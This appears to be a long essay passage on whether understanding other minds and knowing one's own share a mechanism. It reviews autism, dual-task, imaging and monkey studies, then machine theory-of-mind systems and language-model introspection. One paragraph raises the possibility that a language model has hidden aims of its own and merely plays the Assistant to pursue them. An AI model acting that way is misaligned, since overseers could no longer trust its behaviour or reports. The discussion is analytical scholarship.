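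This result fits the view that a single faculty handles both mindreading and metacognition. It counts against Nichols and Stich, and against Goldman, who all expected metacognition to be intact in autism. But the autistic group's ratios varied widely (*SD* = 1.74), so some autistic participants must have done better than the typical comparison participant. The contrast between the two tasks only just reached significance (*p* = .05).

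The link with mindreading was also weak. Participants who better described animated triangles that seemed to deceive or coax each other had somewhat more accurate confidence (*r* = .24), but the correlation was significant only in a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect in only one direction. A second mindreading test, in which participants name people's feelings from photographs of their eyes, showed no link. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small to detect correlations of the expected size.

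Autism might also involve separate difficulties with understanding other minds and understanding one's own. Or the difficulty with one's own mind might come first and cause the other. Nobody seems to have defended this version of the self-first view, but Nicholson and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule it out.

### Why the autism results differ

*A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) combined 17 studies in which 412 autistic and 453 comparison participants judged their own performance. On average, the autistic participants were moderately less accurate, but effect sizes varied widely across experiments, from about −1.4 (a large disadvantage for the autistic group) to about +1.0 (a large advantage). The difference was moderate in children and small in adults.

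The type of judgement may matter. In a judgement-of-learning task, people study pairs of words and predict which ones they will remember. *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults* (Grainger, Williams and Lind, 2016) reported that autistic adolescents and adults made these predictions with typical accuracy. *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* (2020) reported a similar result for eyewitness memory. Autistic and comparison participants were both more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and the groups did not differ significantly.

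One recent study even found an autistic advantage. Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, asked 33 autistic people aged 16 to 35 and a matched comparison group to mentally rotate three-dimensional shapes. The comparison group was more accurate, but the autistic group was better at telling when it had made a mistake, relative to its accuracy. Part of this advantage may come from the measurement, because ratios like the one above don't completely remove the influence of task performance. Ordin and colleagues suggest that autistic people take in more visual detail and so have more evidence for judging their answers. A mindreading-first theorist could accept this, since better evidence should improve self-interpretation. But if good evidence can make up for a weak faculty, a typical or superior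 score no longer counts against the theory, and a poor score becomes weaker evidence for it.

The small difference in adults raises a similar problem if autistic adults have caught up in judging their own minds but still find other people's difficult to read. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found something like this in 21 autistic adults and 20 comparison adults of similar age and IQ. Participants chose, for example, which of two pictures contained more dots, and then bet between one and five pence on their choice. The autistic group did clearly worse on a mindreading test that used a short film, but contrary to the researchers' expectation, the two groups' bets tracked their accuracy about equally well.

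The autistic adults took longer to bet, averaging 2.09 seconds compared with 1.83 in the comparison group, although they took no longer to choose a picture. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that they reached the same accuracy by slower, more deliberate reasoning. In the comparison group, people who did better on the film test also bet much faster (*r* = −.73). The autistic group showed no significant link, which would make sense if they were using a different method.

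Compensation of this kind is plausible, but it can explain away almost any good result. The experiment also used bets. If Nicholson and colleagues are right that people can bet well without thinking about their own minds, equal betting accuracy doesn't show that autistic adults have intact self-knowledge. Anyone who accepts the 2020 interpretation of the gambling task can't consistently count this result against a shared faculty. The typical judgements of learning are stronger evidence against one, because people had to explicitly predict their own memory.

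### Listening to a voice while judging one's own answer

Autistic and comparison participants may differ in many ways besides mindreading, so in their second experiment Nicholson and colleagues tried to make mindreading temporarily less available to people without autism. They used a dual-task design, on the assumption that two tasks should interfere with each other if they need the same limited resource.

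The experiment had 160 participants, mostly students, with 40 in each of four conditions. Half did the gambling task and half the confidence task, either on its own or while listening to actors speak phrases through headphones. After each phrase, the listeners heard two words and had to repeat the one that described the speaker's state of mind. For "That's not what I was told", the options were "uneasy" (correct) and "provoked".

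Listening did not significantly affect gambling. In the confidence task, it lowered the average ratio from 1.52 to 0.02 (*d* = 0.47), but people told the patches apart just as well.

Any second task might have had this effect, so a third experiment gave two new groups of 31 people something else to do while they judged their confidence. One group heard the same recordings but only had to say whether the speaker was male or female. Since these people might have picked up the speaker's feelings without trying, the other group heard the words in reverse order and in a neutral voice, as in "home at helps never he". The averages for all four groups, with standard deviations in brackets, were as follows:

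| Second task | Meta-*d*′ | Meta-*d*′ / *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 (0.76) | 1.52 (2.20) |
| Naming the speaker's state of mind | 1.13 (1.05) | 0.02 (3.98) |
| Male or female, ordinary sentences | 1.14 (0.77) | 1.02 (1.06) |
| Male or female, reversed sentences | 1.43 (0.83) | 1.73 (2.36) |

Nicholson and colleagues relied on the ratio in the last column. By that measure, only the mindreading task significantly impaired performance, and people who did it scored lower than those who heard ordinary sentences (*d* = 0.49) or reversed ones (*d* = 0.62). They concluded that mindreading in particular interferes with judging one's own confidence.

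The meta-*d*′ column makes this less convincing. A ratio can become extreme when its denominator is close to zero, and a standard deviation of 3.98 around an average of 0.02 suggests that this happened to some participants. Meta-*d*′ is steadier, and because the four groups told the patches apart about equally well, there was little difference in performance to correct for. Saying whether a speaker was male or female lowered meta-*d*′ as much as naming the speaker's state of mind, at least with ordinary sentences. Perhaps the listeners who judged the speaker's sex also picked up what the speaker felt, but then the case for a specific effect depends on the reversed sentences. There, the gap between 1.43 and 1.13 is only about a third of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish reliably from chance with groups of this size.

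The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, describe the control task as similarly demanding, but Nicholson and colleagues point out that choosing between new emotion words every time may take more attention and working memory than repeatedly choosing between "male" and "female". They also recruited the control groups for a separate experiment instead of randomly assigning people to all four conditions. A replication with random assignment and a control task as hard as the mindreading one would be much stronger evidence.

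### What interference could establish

Even if a better experiment confirmed that mindreading specifically interferes with confidence judgements, it wouldn't show which ability comes first, because two tasks can compete for a mechanism whichever one it originally served. Carruthers can say that judging one's confidence requires the mindreading faculty. Goldman can say that naming a speaker's state of mind requires introspection, which is then less available for judging one's own confidence. Someone who believes in one faculty with an inner channel would predict the same result. Nicholson and colleagues accept that their dual-task results are consistent with a self-first account, so their case against Goldman depends on the autism evidence, which is less consistent.

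Interference is a bigger problem for Nichols and Stich, who would not predict it between two separate mechanisms. But their view leaves open whether the mechanisms share any concepts. The confidence task also may not test the monitor they proposed. If a participant thinks the left patch is lighter, the monitor produces the belief "I believe that the left patch is lighter", but no estimate of how likely she is to be right. To judge that, she may have to reason about her own eyesight and how hard the choice felt, and Nichols and Stich think people use theory of mind for such reasoning. It would be fairer to ask people, while they listen to the voices, what they have just decided or wanted.

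Katyal and Fleming suggest a compromise about confidence. When people judge their own accuracy, they can use private cues, such as how unclear the patches looked, that they lack when they judge someone else's. Other cues, such as how long an answer took, are available in both cases, and people may process them in the same way whoever gave the answer. If so, two confidence tasks could give different results because they encourage people to use different cues.

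### Separate brain regions

Carruthers's single faculty should correspond to a single brain network, so imaging should provide another test. Li, Dai and Jia (2022), in *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, had 34 students learn 30 pairs of Chinese words, then predict how likely they were to remember the second word of each pair. The students also made the same prediction about another person, whom they had to name. The researchers used infrared light to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. The right fusiform gyrus, which the researchers link to memory retrieval, was more active when students judged themselves. When they judged the other person, several other areas were more active, including the right temporoparietal junction, which often responds when people think about other minds.

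Li and colleagues took this as support for two systems. But a student predicting whether she will remember a word can try to recall it, and she can't search another person's memory, so the two predictions call for different evidence even if one faculty interprets it all. The infrared method also can't measure activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, deep between the two halves of the brain, where other studies have found activity related to metacognition.

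A 2022 study, *Metacognition and mentalizing are associated with distinct neural representations of decision uncertainty*, implicates different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex in metacognition and mentalizing (another word for mindreading), according to a commentary by Suzuki (2022), *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain*. When participants estimated uncertainty that they weren't feeling at that moment, they used two regions elsewhere in the brain that also contribute to metacognition, which the researchers read as support for simulation. But the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is important for uncertainty people are currently experiencing, did not become active, so if participants were simulating, they don't seem to have recreated the whole state.

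Brain stimulation can show more than imaging about what a region contributes, because it changes the region's activity. *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* (2025) used weak alternating currents to alter activity near the front of the brain while people judged how confident they were in their preferences. The researchers concluded that the frontopolar cortex helps make these judgements accurate by communicating with areas that represent how strong a preference is. They found no evidence that it contributes to mindreading, which they tested with a task in which a character doesn't see a ball change places.

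These results give some support to partly separate mechanisms and count somewhat against Carruthers's prediction of a shared network. They don't refute it, because the frontopolar cortex might supply evidence about a preference to a mindreading faculty located elsewhere. Self-knowledge may also depend on more than one mechanism. Carpenter and Williams describe patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex who could judge their confidence accurately, but couldn't predict whether they would recognise an answer they had failed to recall.

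### Schizophrenia and the opposite dissociation

Autism doesn't clearly show poor mindreading with intact self-knowledge, but schizophrenia might show the reverse, good mindreading with impaired self-knowledge. Some people with schizophrenia feel that another person controls their movements or has put a thought into their head. Nichols and Stich argued that these patients have a damaged monitor, and pointed to evidence that some of them do well on mindreading tests. This pattern would be a problem for both Goldman and Carruthers.

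A woman who complains that someone has put a thought into her head knows what the thought is but is wrong about where it came from. Carruthers attributes this error to a fault in the system that predicts the results of a person's own actions. Normally the brain predicts what a movement or a sentence of inner speech will feel like, and it feels like one's own when the experience matches the prediction. When the prediction fails, the woman's inner speech seems to come from outside, and her intact mindreading faculty interprets it as someone else's. This explanation seems at least as good as one that appeals to a broken self-monitoring mechanism, since that fault would more naturally leave her unable to say what she was thinking.

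### Monkeys that bet on their answers

Macaques seem unable to represent what others believe, but some researchers think they can represent their own uncertainty. If they can, at least one kind of self-knowledge can exist without full mindreading, a dissociation that no human patient shows. This would be a serious problem for Carruthers's account of how the two abilities evolved.

Nate Kornell and colleagues trained monkeys on a task much like the human gambling task. A monkey chose, for example, the longest of several lines, then touched one of two symbols to place a large or small bet. The monkeys tended to bet more when they were right. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the monkeys monitored their own uncertainty and bet accordingly.

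Carruthers thinks a monkey could do this without thinking about its own mind. When the lines differ clearly, the monkey chooses quickly and easily. Easy processing, which psychologists call fluency, feels good, and this makes the large bet more attractive. A hard choice feels worse, so the monkey prefers the small bet. If he is right, the monkey's betting is metacognitive only in the broad sense and isn't the kind of self-knowledge in dispute.

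Nicholson and colleagues' results make this explanation more plausible. On average, autistic participants gambled as accurately as others, and a mindreading task didn't significantly affect students' gambling. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, autistic adults were less accurate when asked about their confidence, but they made good use of a chance to skip hard trials, another option psychologists give monkeys. If people can bet well or skip hard trials without representing their uncertainty, monkeys may be able to as well.

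The argument depends partly on the assumption that confidence judgements require mindreading resources, but a second argument doesn't rely on this. In the experiment with autistic and comparison participants, people who judged their confidence accurately were no better than others at gambling (*r* = −.001), which would be odd if both tasks measured the same ability. But the scores were so variable that a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. Nicholson and colleagues also allow that metacognition may consist of several abilities, with gambling drawing on one and verbal reports on another, and that monkeys might represent their own uncertainty even if people don't need to.

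Making an answer feel misleadingly easy wouldn't show whether monkeys can think about their own uncertainty. A monkey might bet too much on such an answer, but people also become overconfident when an answer comes easily, even though they can think about their uncertainty. The feeling of ease can guide a bet directly, or it can serve as evidence for the thought "I am sure". To show that monkeys have this thought, researchers would need a task in which the feeling alone leads to the wrong bet and only an animal that represents its own uncertainty could correct for it.

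## What each account predicts about socially capable AI

Whether an AI system that understands others well must also represent itself depends partly on what counts as self-representation. A monkey that bets sensibly on its answers may be responding to its own uncertainty without having any thoughts about that uncertainty, and the same could be true of a machine.

Suppose that a hospital robot carries medicines between wards. If a patient changes beds while a nurse is at lunch, the robot works out that the nurse will go to the old bed. This is other-modeling, which means representing what another agent knows, believes, wants or will do, by whatever method. The robot might also represent itself in any of three ways:

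- **Listing itself as one agent among others.** Its map of the ward has an entry for the robot, with a position and a destination, beside the entries for the nurses.
- **Tracking what it knows and doesn't know.** It has no record of which bed a new patient is in, so it asks before setting out.
- **Having access to its own internal states.** It can report that it has just changed its plan because the change itself leads to the report, and not because it notices that it is rolling down a different corridor.

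A robot can have one of these without the others. Its map could include as little about the robot itself as about a visitor. A robot that asks for a bed number whenever its records lack one responds to its own ignorance, but it needn't represent itself as ignorant.

### From people to machines

Carruthers, Goldman, Gordon, and Nichols and Stich developed their accounts to explain people, so what the accounts imply about machines mostly has to be inferred. A few writers on AI have drawn the connection.

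If the mindreading-first account applies to the robot, the inference goes like this:

1. To attribute beliefs to nurses, the robot needs a concept of belief and some rules that connect beliefs with what people see and do.
2. Nothing restricts these rules to other people. Anyone who missed the patient's move will probably think she is in her old bed, and that includes the robot.
3. To apply the rule to itself, the robot must list itself among the agents that the rule covers. It also needs a reason to do so, such as a nurse asking what it thinks.
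4. It needs evidence about itself, for instance a log of where it has been and what its cameras recorded.

Social competence therefore gives the robot the concepts and inferences for self-attribution, but the robot may never apply them to itself, or may apply them badly because it lacks evidence. An engineer would have to supply that evidence by giving the robot some equivalent of the inner speech and imagery that people rely on in Carruthers's theory. But if the robot predicts what nurses will do only from patterns in their movements, without any concept of belief, then it also lacks the concept it needs to attribute beliefs to itself.

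Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, suggests that social life gives people a reason to apply mindreading to themselves. A man with a spear approaches a woman who has an axe beside her. To predict whether she will pick it up, he has to consider whether she thinks he is aggressive, so his model of her includes her model of him. Dix thinks that self-knowledge began when people started to use such models of themselves directly, rather than as part of a model of someone else, and recommends building robots in the same order. A robot that models people's models of it would already have a model of itself.

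This is an explicit argument from other-modeling to self-representation in AI, but the resulting self-model could be quite wrong. Dix imagines a fearful robot that acts aggressively to seem confident and comes to "believe" its own bravado. This robot lists itself as an agent and attributes a state to itself, but it has no access to its fear. A robot also has to recognise that it is the one the other person has in mind. It could accurately model a nurse's belief that the robot by the lift is broken without realising that it is the robot by the lift.

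Under Goldman's self-first account, the implication depends on how the robot predicts people. If it predicts a nurse by simulating her, it must recognise the result as a decision, or as annoyance, before it can attribute that state to her, so it would need access to at least some of its own internal states. But if it learned to predict nurses from video, Goldman's account implies nothing about whether it represents itself.

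*Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (2020) interprets simulation theory as making self-awareness a prerequisite for theory of mind, and suggests that self-aware machines might therefore be able to understand others. They might, but self-awareness may not be enough by itself. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) makes simulation a design principle by proposing that a machine with no evidence about another agent should use its own thinking process to simulate that agent. A machine could do this without knowing anything about itself, since it can run a process without representing it. Gordon would agree, because the simulator in his account never introspects and needs no concept of itself at the start.

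If Nichols and Stich are right, a machine could have either mindreading or self-knowledge without the other. An engineer could easily add their monitor to the robot. The monitor would work just as well in a machine that had never modeled anybody, though it is doubtful that such a machine would understand the words "I believe that". On the account with one mechanism and two modes of access, social competence provides that understanding, but the engineer still has to build the inner channel.

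Experiments on a machine can't show how people know themselves. They can only count for or against applying an account to that machine.

| Account | What competence at modeling others implies | What would count against applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Mindreading-first | The system has the concepts and inferences for self-attribution, but may lack a reason or the evidence to use them on itself | It accurately reports internal states that it could not have inferred from its behaviour, circumstances or earlier output |
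| One mechanism, two modes of access | The system has the concepts for self-attribution, but may lack an inner channel | It still identifies its own beliefs and wants after losing the ability to attribute any to others |
| Self-first (Goldman) | If it simulates others, it has access to some of its own states; otherwise nothing | It attributes states to others by simulation but can't identify the same states in itself |
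| Simulation without introspection (Gordon) | Nothing at the start | Its simulations fail unless it first identifies its own states |
| Two mechanisms | Nothing | Improving or damaging one ability reliably changes the other, even when general skills stay the same |

The result in the first row would be the hardest to establish, because an experimenter would have to rule out every piece of evidence the system might have used.

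### An observer with no self-model

Three systems from 2018 are primitive by today's standards, but it is fairly clear what each represents. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that predicts what simple artificial agents will do as they move around a grid. One part summarises how an agent behaved in earlier episodes, another summarises what it has done in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. The researchers didn't give ToMnet any rules about beliefs or goals.

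ToMnet was tested on a version of the Sally-Anne task. An agent sees the blue object that it prefers, but has to visit another square before it can collect the object. When it reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent can see only two squares in each direction, so if it has walked far enough away, it misses the swap and heads back to where the blue object used to be. ToMnet sees the whole grid, yet it predicted that agents would go back after a swap they couldn't see and would be much less likely to do so after one they could. It didn't fully account for the limits of the agents' vision, and expected distant swaps to affect them somewhat. Its predictions followed much the same pattern even when its training had included no swaps.

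Rabinowitz and colleagues say that ToMnet must have learned to separate what it knows itself from what the agent can know. To do this, the network needs only a representation of where the objects are and another of what the agent has seen. It doesn't have to represent the first as its own view. It isn't on the grid and takes no actions there, and the task doesn't require it to detect its own ignorance. The task therefore requires none of the three kinds of self-representation.

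It is less certain that ToMnet represents beliefs. A replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) found that a version of the network predicted agents' paths accurately, but attributed this mostly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which involved false beliefs. The original network's success after training without swaps is harder to explain this way. But if the explanation is right, ToMnet lacks the concepts that a mindreading-first theorist would expect it to be able to apply to itself.

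Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to state what agents believed, using the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were. They note that people rarely get such good information about others' beliefs, and suggest that people might instead learn from metacognitive access to their own mental states. That would be a self-first source of training data, though ToMnet itself had no such access.

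### Using one's own policy to understand a partner

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took inspiration from simulation theory. In one of their games, two agents collect coins of three colours. Each has a goal colour that the other can't see. Both gain from coins of either goal colour and lose from coins of the third, so each does better if it can work out its partner's goal colour.

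Each agent has a policy, a neural network *f* that chooses moves. It uses the same network, with the same learned parameters θ, in two ways:

- to choose its own move: *f*(own view, own goal, guess at partner's goal; θ)
- to interpret its partner's move: *f*(partner's view, guess at partner's goal, own goal; θ)

When the partner moves, the agent runs the second version to see what it would have done in the partner's place with the goal it currently estimates the partner to have. It then adjusts that estimate, usually ten times per move, to make the partner's actual move more probable. Across three games, agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. In the coin game, they collected more coins of their partner's colour than of the harmful colour. Two comparison systems that didn't explicitly estimate the partner's goal could predict its next move about half the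 time, but they didn't learn to distinguish those two kinds of coin.

An agent that reuses its own policy to predict its partner's behavior represents itself in one respect, because its input distinguishes its own position and goal from its partner's, although the programmers set up this distinction in advance. But it doesn't represent its policy. It runs the policy from a different starting point, much as a man can try on a coat to find out whether it will fit his twin without knowing his own measurements.

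The agent also doesn't track its own knowledge in a way that affects its play. It can spread its guess over several goals, which amounts to a record of uncertainty. But it passes only the most likely goal to its policy, so it acts the same way whether the evidence overwhelmingly or barely favours one colour.

Goldman could object that the agent has a simple form of access to its states, because its network has separate places for goals and positions and so never confuses them. But the programmers built in that separation. The agent has only one kind of attitude, so it never has to tell wanting from fearing, which is the problem Goldman thought introspection had to solve. The design is closer to Gordon's view, and it suggests that an agent can use simulation to model others usefully without access to its own internal states.

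The design also builds in an egocentric error. The last goal in each formula should be what the player thinks the other player wants, but when the agent takes its partner's place, it fills in its own true goal, which the partner can't see. Goldman would call this a failure of quarantining. More generally, Raileanu and colleagues assumed that the partner is just like the agent and left other cases to later work. In another game, one player had to stand on a switch while the other walked through a door, and agents could interpret a partner only if they had learned to play both roles.

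### Robots that simulate themselves

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes robots that contain a model of themselves. According to *Experiments in artificial culture* (2022), the robot's internal simulator models the robot and its surroundings, and includes an exact copy of its controller, the program that decides how it moves. Twice a second, the robot typically tests 30 possible actions by simulating ten seconds ahead, and uses the predicted consequences to decide what to do.

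In one experiment, such a robot had to travel down a corridor past five others without getting too close. It simulated itself in detail but treated the others as objects that would keep going straight unless something was in the way. This was enough to keep it at a safe distance. Winfield calls the combination simulation for the self and theory for others. When two such robots approached each other, they usually passed without trouble. But in one of five trials, each wrongly expected the other to go straight, so they turned into each other's path and had to manoeuvre around each other, as pedestrians sometimes do.

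In other experiments, a robot modeled another robot exactly as it modeled itself to work out the goal behind the other's actions. Winfield warns that a robot that can predict itself can't necessarily predict others, and that extending this ability to others is straightforward only if they are of the same kind.

The copied controller gives a robot information about its own likely behaviour that an onlooker doesn't have. This is a kind of privileged access, but it doesn't let the robot detect its current beliefs or goals as such. The corridor robot also has a detailed self-model and only a crude model of others, while ToMnet has the reverse. An engineer can therefore build either ability without the other, at least for simple worlds, so a machine that is good at modeling others need not represent itself. The two abilities may still tend to develop together in systems that learn both from the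 same data, as large language models do.

### Theory of mind directed inward

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's report about itself as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They note that this matches accounts on which people apply their theory of mind to themselves. They take no position on how people introspect, and leave open that language models might have more direct methods. Their definition is broader than Carruthers's because it includes much of what he calls self-interpretation, which he contrasts with introspection.

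Comșa and Shanahan illustrate it with two cases. In one, a Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They think the model was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work, so they don't count the description as introspection.

In the other case, Comșa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random, and the model has no direct access to it. At a low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about stampeding hordes and "love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". The setting affected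 the sentence, and the sentence led to the answer, so these reports meet the definition. The model wasn't always right, and they weren't trying to measure how often it was.

A mindreading-first theorist would expect cases like this. The user's question gave the model a reason to consider itself, and the sentence it had written was its evidence. But anyone else who read the sentence could have drawn the same conclusion, so the model had no privileged access. Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could even be given another model's conversation and continue it as its own. They reduce this problem by having the model write the sentence and judge it within a single response. If the model reasoned in text that the user never saw, it would have private evidence, as people do when they interpret their inner speech. The case still wouldn't settle whether the model knows its own attitudes, since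 temperature isn't a belief or a desire.

Comșa and Shanahan also mention Browning and Veit's conjecture that robots with social goals may need to introspect their own states to understand the people they deal with. This points towards the self-first view. ToMnet and Raileanu's agents show that simple modeling of others doesn't require introspection, but neither had to model anything as varied as a person.

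### The Assistant as one character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how AI assistants come to behave as they do. Developers first train a language model to predict how texts continue. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. In this way it learns to produce many characters, including real people, fictional people and machines. Further training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to.

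Marks and colleagues find support for this in how assistants describe themselves. A Claude model explaining why people crave sugar wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Studies of models' internal activity also find that models represent the Assistant partly with features they also use for other characters. For example, features for secrecy or sarcasm respond to texts in which people show those traits. When researchers activate these features artificially, the Assistant shows the traits too. Marks and colleagues caution that the features a model reuses may be easier to interpret than those it learns specially for the Assistant, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

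If this is right, a language model first learns to model others in training and later applies the same resources to the Assistant. The parallel with Gopnik and Carruthers is an inference, since the persona selection model is a theory of how assistants behave, not of self-knowledge. That theory also doesn't show that language models simulate others in Goldman's sense. When Marks and colleagues say that a model simulates Linda, they mean that it produces plausible behaviour for her, which it could do using something more like a theory.

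Calling the result self-knowledge raises a further difficulty. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the language model that produces it, roughly as one distinguishes a character from an author. An author can know everything about a character and still know little about herself. Similarly, a language model could represent the Assistant's beliefs and wishes in detail without representing anything about its own computation. Representing the Assistant would count as self-knowledge only if the Assistant is the right thing to call the model's "self".

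Tracking what one knows raises the same problem. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have made the mistake herself. To tell which has happened in its own output, a language model would have to distinguish what it can get right from what the Assistant would plausibly know. A model that predicts a helpful expert would have an answer might produce a confident one without a good basis for it.

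Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. On one view they discuss, the language model only runs the character, while on another the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to achieve them. If the second view is right, even a perfect model of the Assistant would leave out the aims that matter most.

### Whether reality corrects the self-model

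The essay *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that the Assistant differs from the other characters because it is a much better model of the system that produces it. The essay discusses an exchange in which the philosopher David Chalmers said that Claude realizes the Assistant and does not merely role-play it. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection model, asked whether a language model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript would also realize Kennedy.

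The essay replies that the real Kennedy could sign a cheque or walk across a room. A language model that took itself to be Kennedy would soon find that it couldn't do these things, and might notice that it knew far more programming languages than he did. One that takes itself to be an AI assistant will find the users and programming tools it expects. The essay lists several sources of evidence from which a model could form a view of itself:

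- what its developers decide, which can simply make something true, as when Anthropic chose the name Claude
- what people and other models have written about language models
- what happens when it acts, for instance when it runs code during training
- possibly, its own internal states

A mindreading-first theorist can accept most of this list. A model can interpret itself by reading about systems of its own kind and by observing the results of its actions, and failed predictions would give it a reason to do so. Only the last source might involve introspection in Carruthers's sense, and the essay offers it as a possibility.

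The argument is convincing where a model's mistakes about itself have consequences. A model that is wrong about whether it can run code will fail at coding tasks, and training will tend to correct it. But the same tasks may never penalise a false belief about whether it is annoyed or how it reached an answer. The essay accepts that developers can choose some of a model's features freely because nothing in the model's experience bears on them. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a much longer work that defends a similar view with different arguments, also concludes that people still have considerable influence over the identities AI systems adopt, but less than many suppose.

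A reader of the essay objected that it conflates the language model with its character. An accurate self-model would include the fact that the system can produce many characters and that its developers have tuned it towards one of them. This seems right, so pressure towards accuracy might lead a model to represent the Assistant as something it does instead of identifying with it.

Models use similar internal features for the Assistant and for other characters, but the essay argues that this finding isn't persuasive. A man who came to believe he was Jesus would probably go on using most of the same representations, with a change in which person he took to be himself. The essay predicts that the Assistant and a character like Kennedy will differ in how accurately they allow the system to predict its own behaviour. It also predicts that developers would struggle to train a model extensively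 on coding while keeping it convinced that it was a president living in the 1960s.

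## Whether language models that model others well also model themselves

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found that many language models are good at keeping track of what other people know but bad at keeping track of what they know themselves. One might have expected them to do both equally well, since a language model learns about people and about AI assistants from the same kind of text.

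Models are trained on many descriptions of people's beliefs, so their own descriptions could be imitations. Ackerman instead used a game in which models have to act on what they and others know. Ackerman's *Introspection in LLMs* compares this approach to the way psychologists test animals, which can't describe their minds.

### Ask, Tell or Pass

The model plays as A, whose teammate is B. Their opponents are C and D. The players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. Players inside the room notice everything that happens there, while players outside notice only who comes and goes. A short story tells A what A has witnessed, then announces that one player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns a point for that player's team. Before that happens, A has three options:

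- Ask another player what is in a container, which costs half a point.
- Tell another player what is in a container, truthfully or not, which also costs half a point.
- Pass, which costs nothing.

One story tests whether the model recognises its own ignorance:

1. C puts an apple in the box while everyone is in the room.
2. A leaves and the others stay.
3. A will have to say what is in the box.

The correct action is to ask B, who is still inside and would have seen anyone move the apple. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to answer at once, but asked B when it could first reason in writing.

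A second story tests whether the model recognises a teammate's ignorance:

1. B puts an apple in the bag and leaves.
2. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag.
3. B will have to say what is in the bag.

B will wrongly say "an apple" unless A pays half a point to tell B about the ball.

Both tasks also include stories in which the relevant player stays in the room, and in those A should pass. In a third task, about true and false beliefs, B always leaves the room, but in half the stories B's belief is still correct and A should save the half point. The fourth task tests whether A helps only its teammate.

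Ackerman gave 28 models from seven developers 26 kinds of story, ten times each, and gave ten people from online groups about AI alignment each kind once. A model that always chose the same action would be right about half the time. The people did well on all four tasks. Without written reasoning, several recent models matched the people at judging what others knew, but no model did much better than chance at judging what it knew itself. Seven of the more capable models averaged 89.3 per cent when judging the teammate's knowledge and 53.2 per cent when judging their own. Five of the seven scored exactly 50 per cent on their own knowledge, as they would if they always chose to pass.

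The gap shrank considerably when the models wrote out their reasoning. The best models were then nearly perfect at judging others, and some also reached human level at judging their own knowledge.

### How well the models understand the teammate

A model could get the teammate task right with the crude rule of telling B whenever B has left the room. That rule would score only 50 per cent on the task about true and false beliefs, because B has always left. The seven models averaged 64.3 per cent on that task. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3 per cent, but the other six scored between 53 and 63, so most of them often paid to tell B something B already believed.

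The models do seem to represent what B believes, though. When Ackerman asked six models in words what B thought was in the container, they named the right object 99.7 per cent of the time in the false-belief stories. Adding irrelevant events to the stories did little to reduce accuracy, but adding changes in what the players knew made successful models less accurate. A model that tracked only who had left the room probably wouldn't show this difference. The models apparently have the information about B's belief but often fail to act on it.

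Models have done worse on other tests of how well they understand others. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what characters would do given what they knew, and notice when a character knew something they had no way of knowing. Most leading models did little better than guessing. The claim that current models understand others well and themselves badly is therefore too simple, even if some models in Ackerman's game do understand others well.

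### Missing information or a missing self-model

The stories about A and B differ in what the text describes, as well as in whose knowledge is in question. The text describes the swap that B missed, but it wouldn't mention someone moving A's apple after A left, because A wasn't there to see it. To recognise A's ignorance, the model has to consider events that the text doesn't describe. It could fail by assuming that nothing happened unless the story mentions it, which would be a mistake about the story rather than about the model itself.

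Some of the written reasoning looks like this mistake. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 restated the rule that players outside the room don't hear about moves inside it, and noted that the others could have done something to the brick in the basket. It then concluded that the brick must still be there because the story described no change, and passed. The model had represented itself as a player who had left the room and might have missed something.

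The scoring also makes the correct action depend on the probability *p* that the apple is still in the box. If A passes and then says "an apple", the team can expect *p* points. If A asks B and gets a truthful answer, the team gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so asking is better only if *p* is below 0.5. A player who knows that the apple may have moved, but thinks it probably hasn't, should pass.

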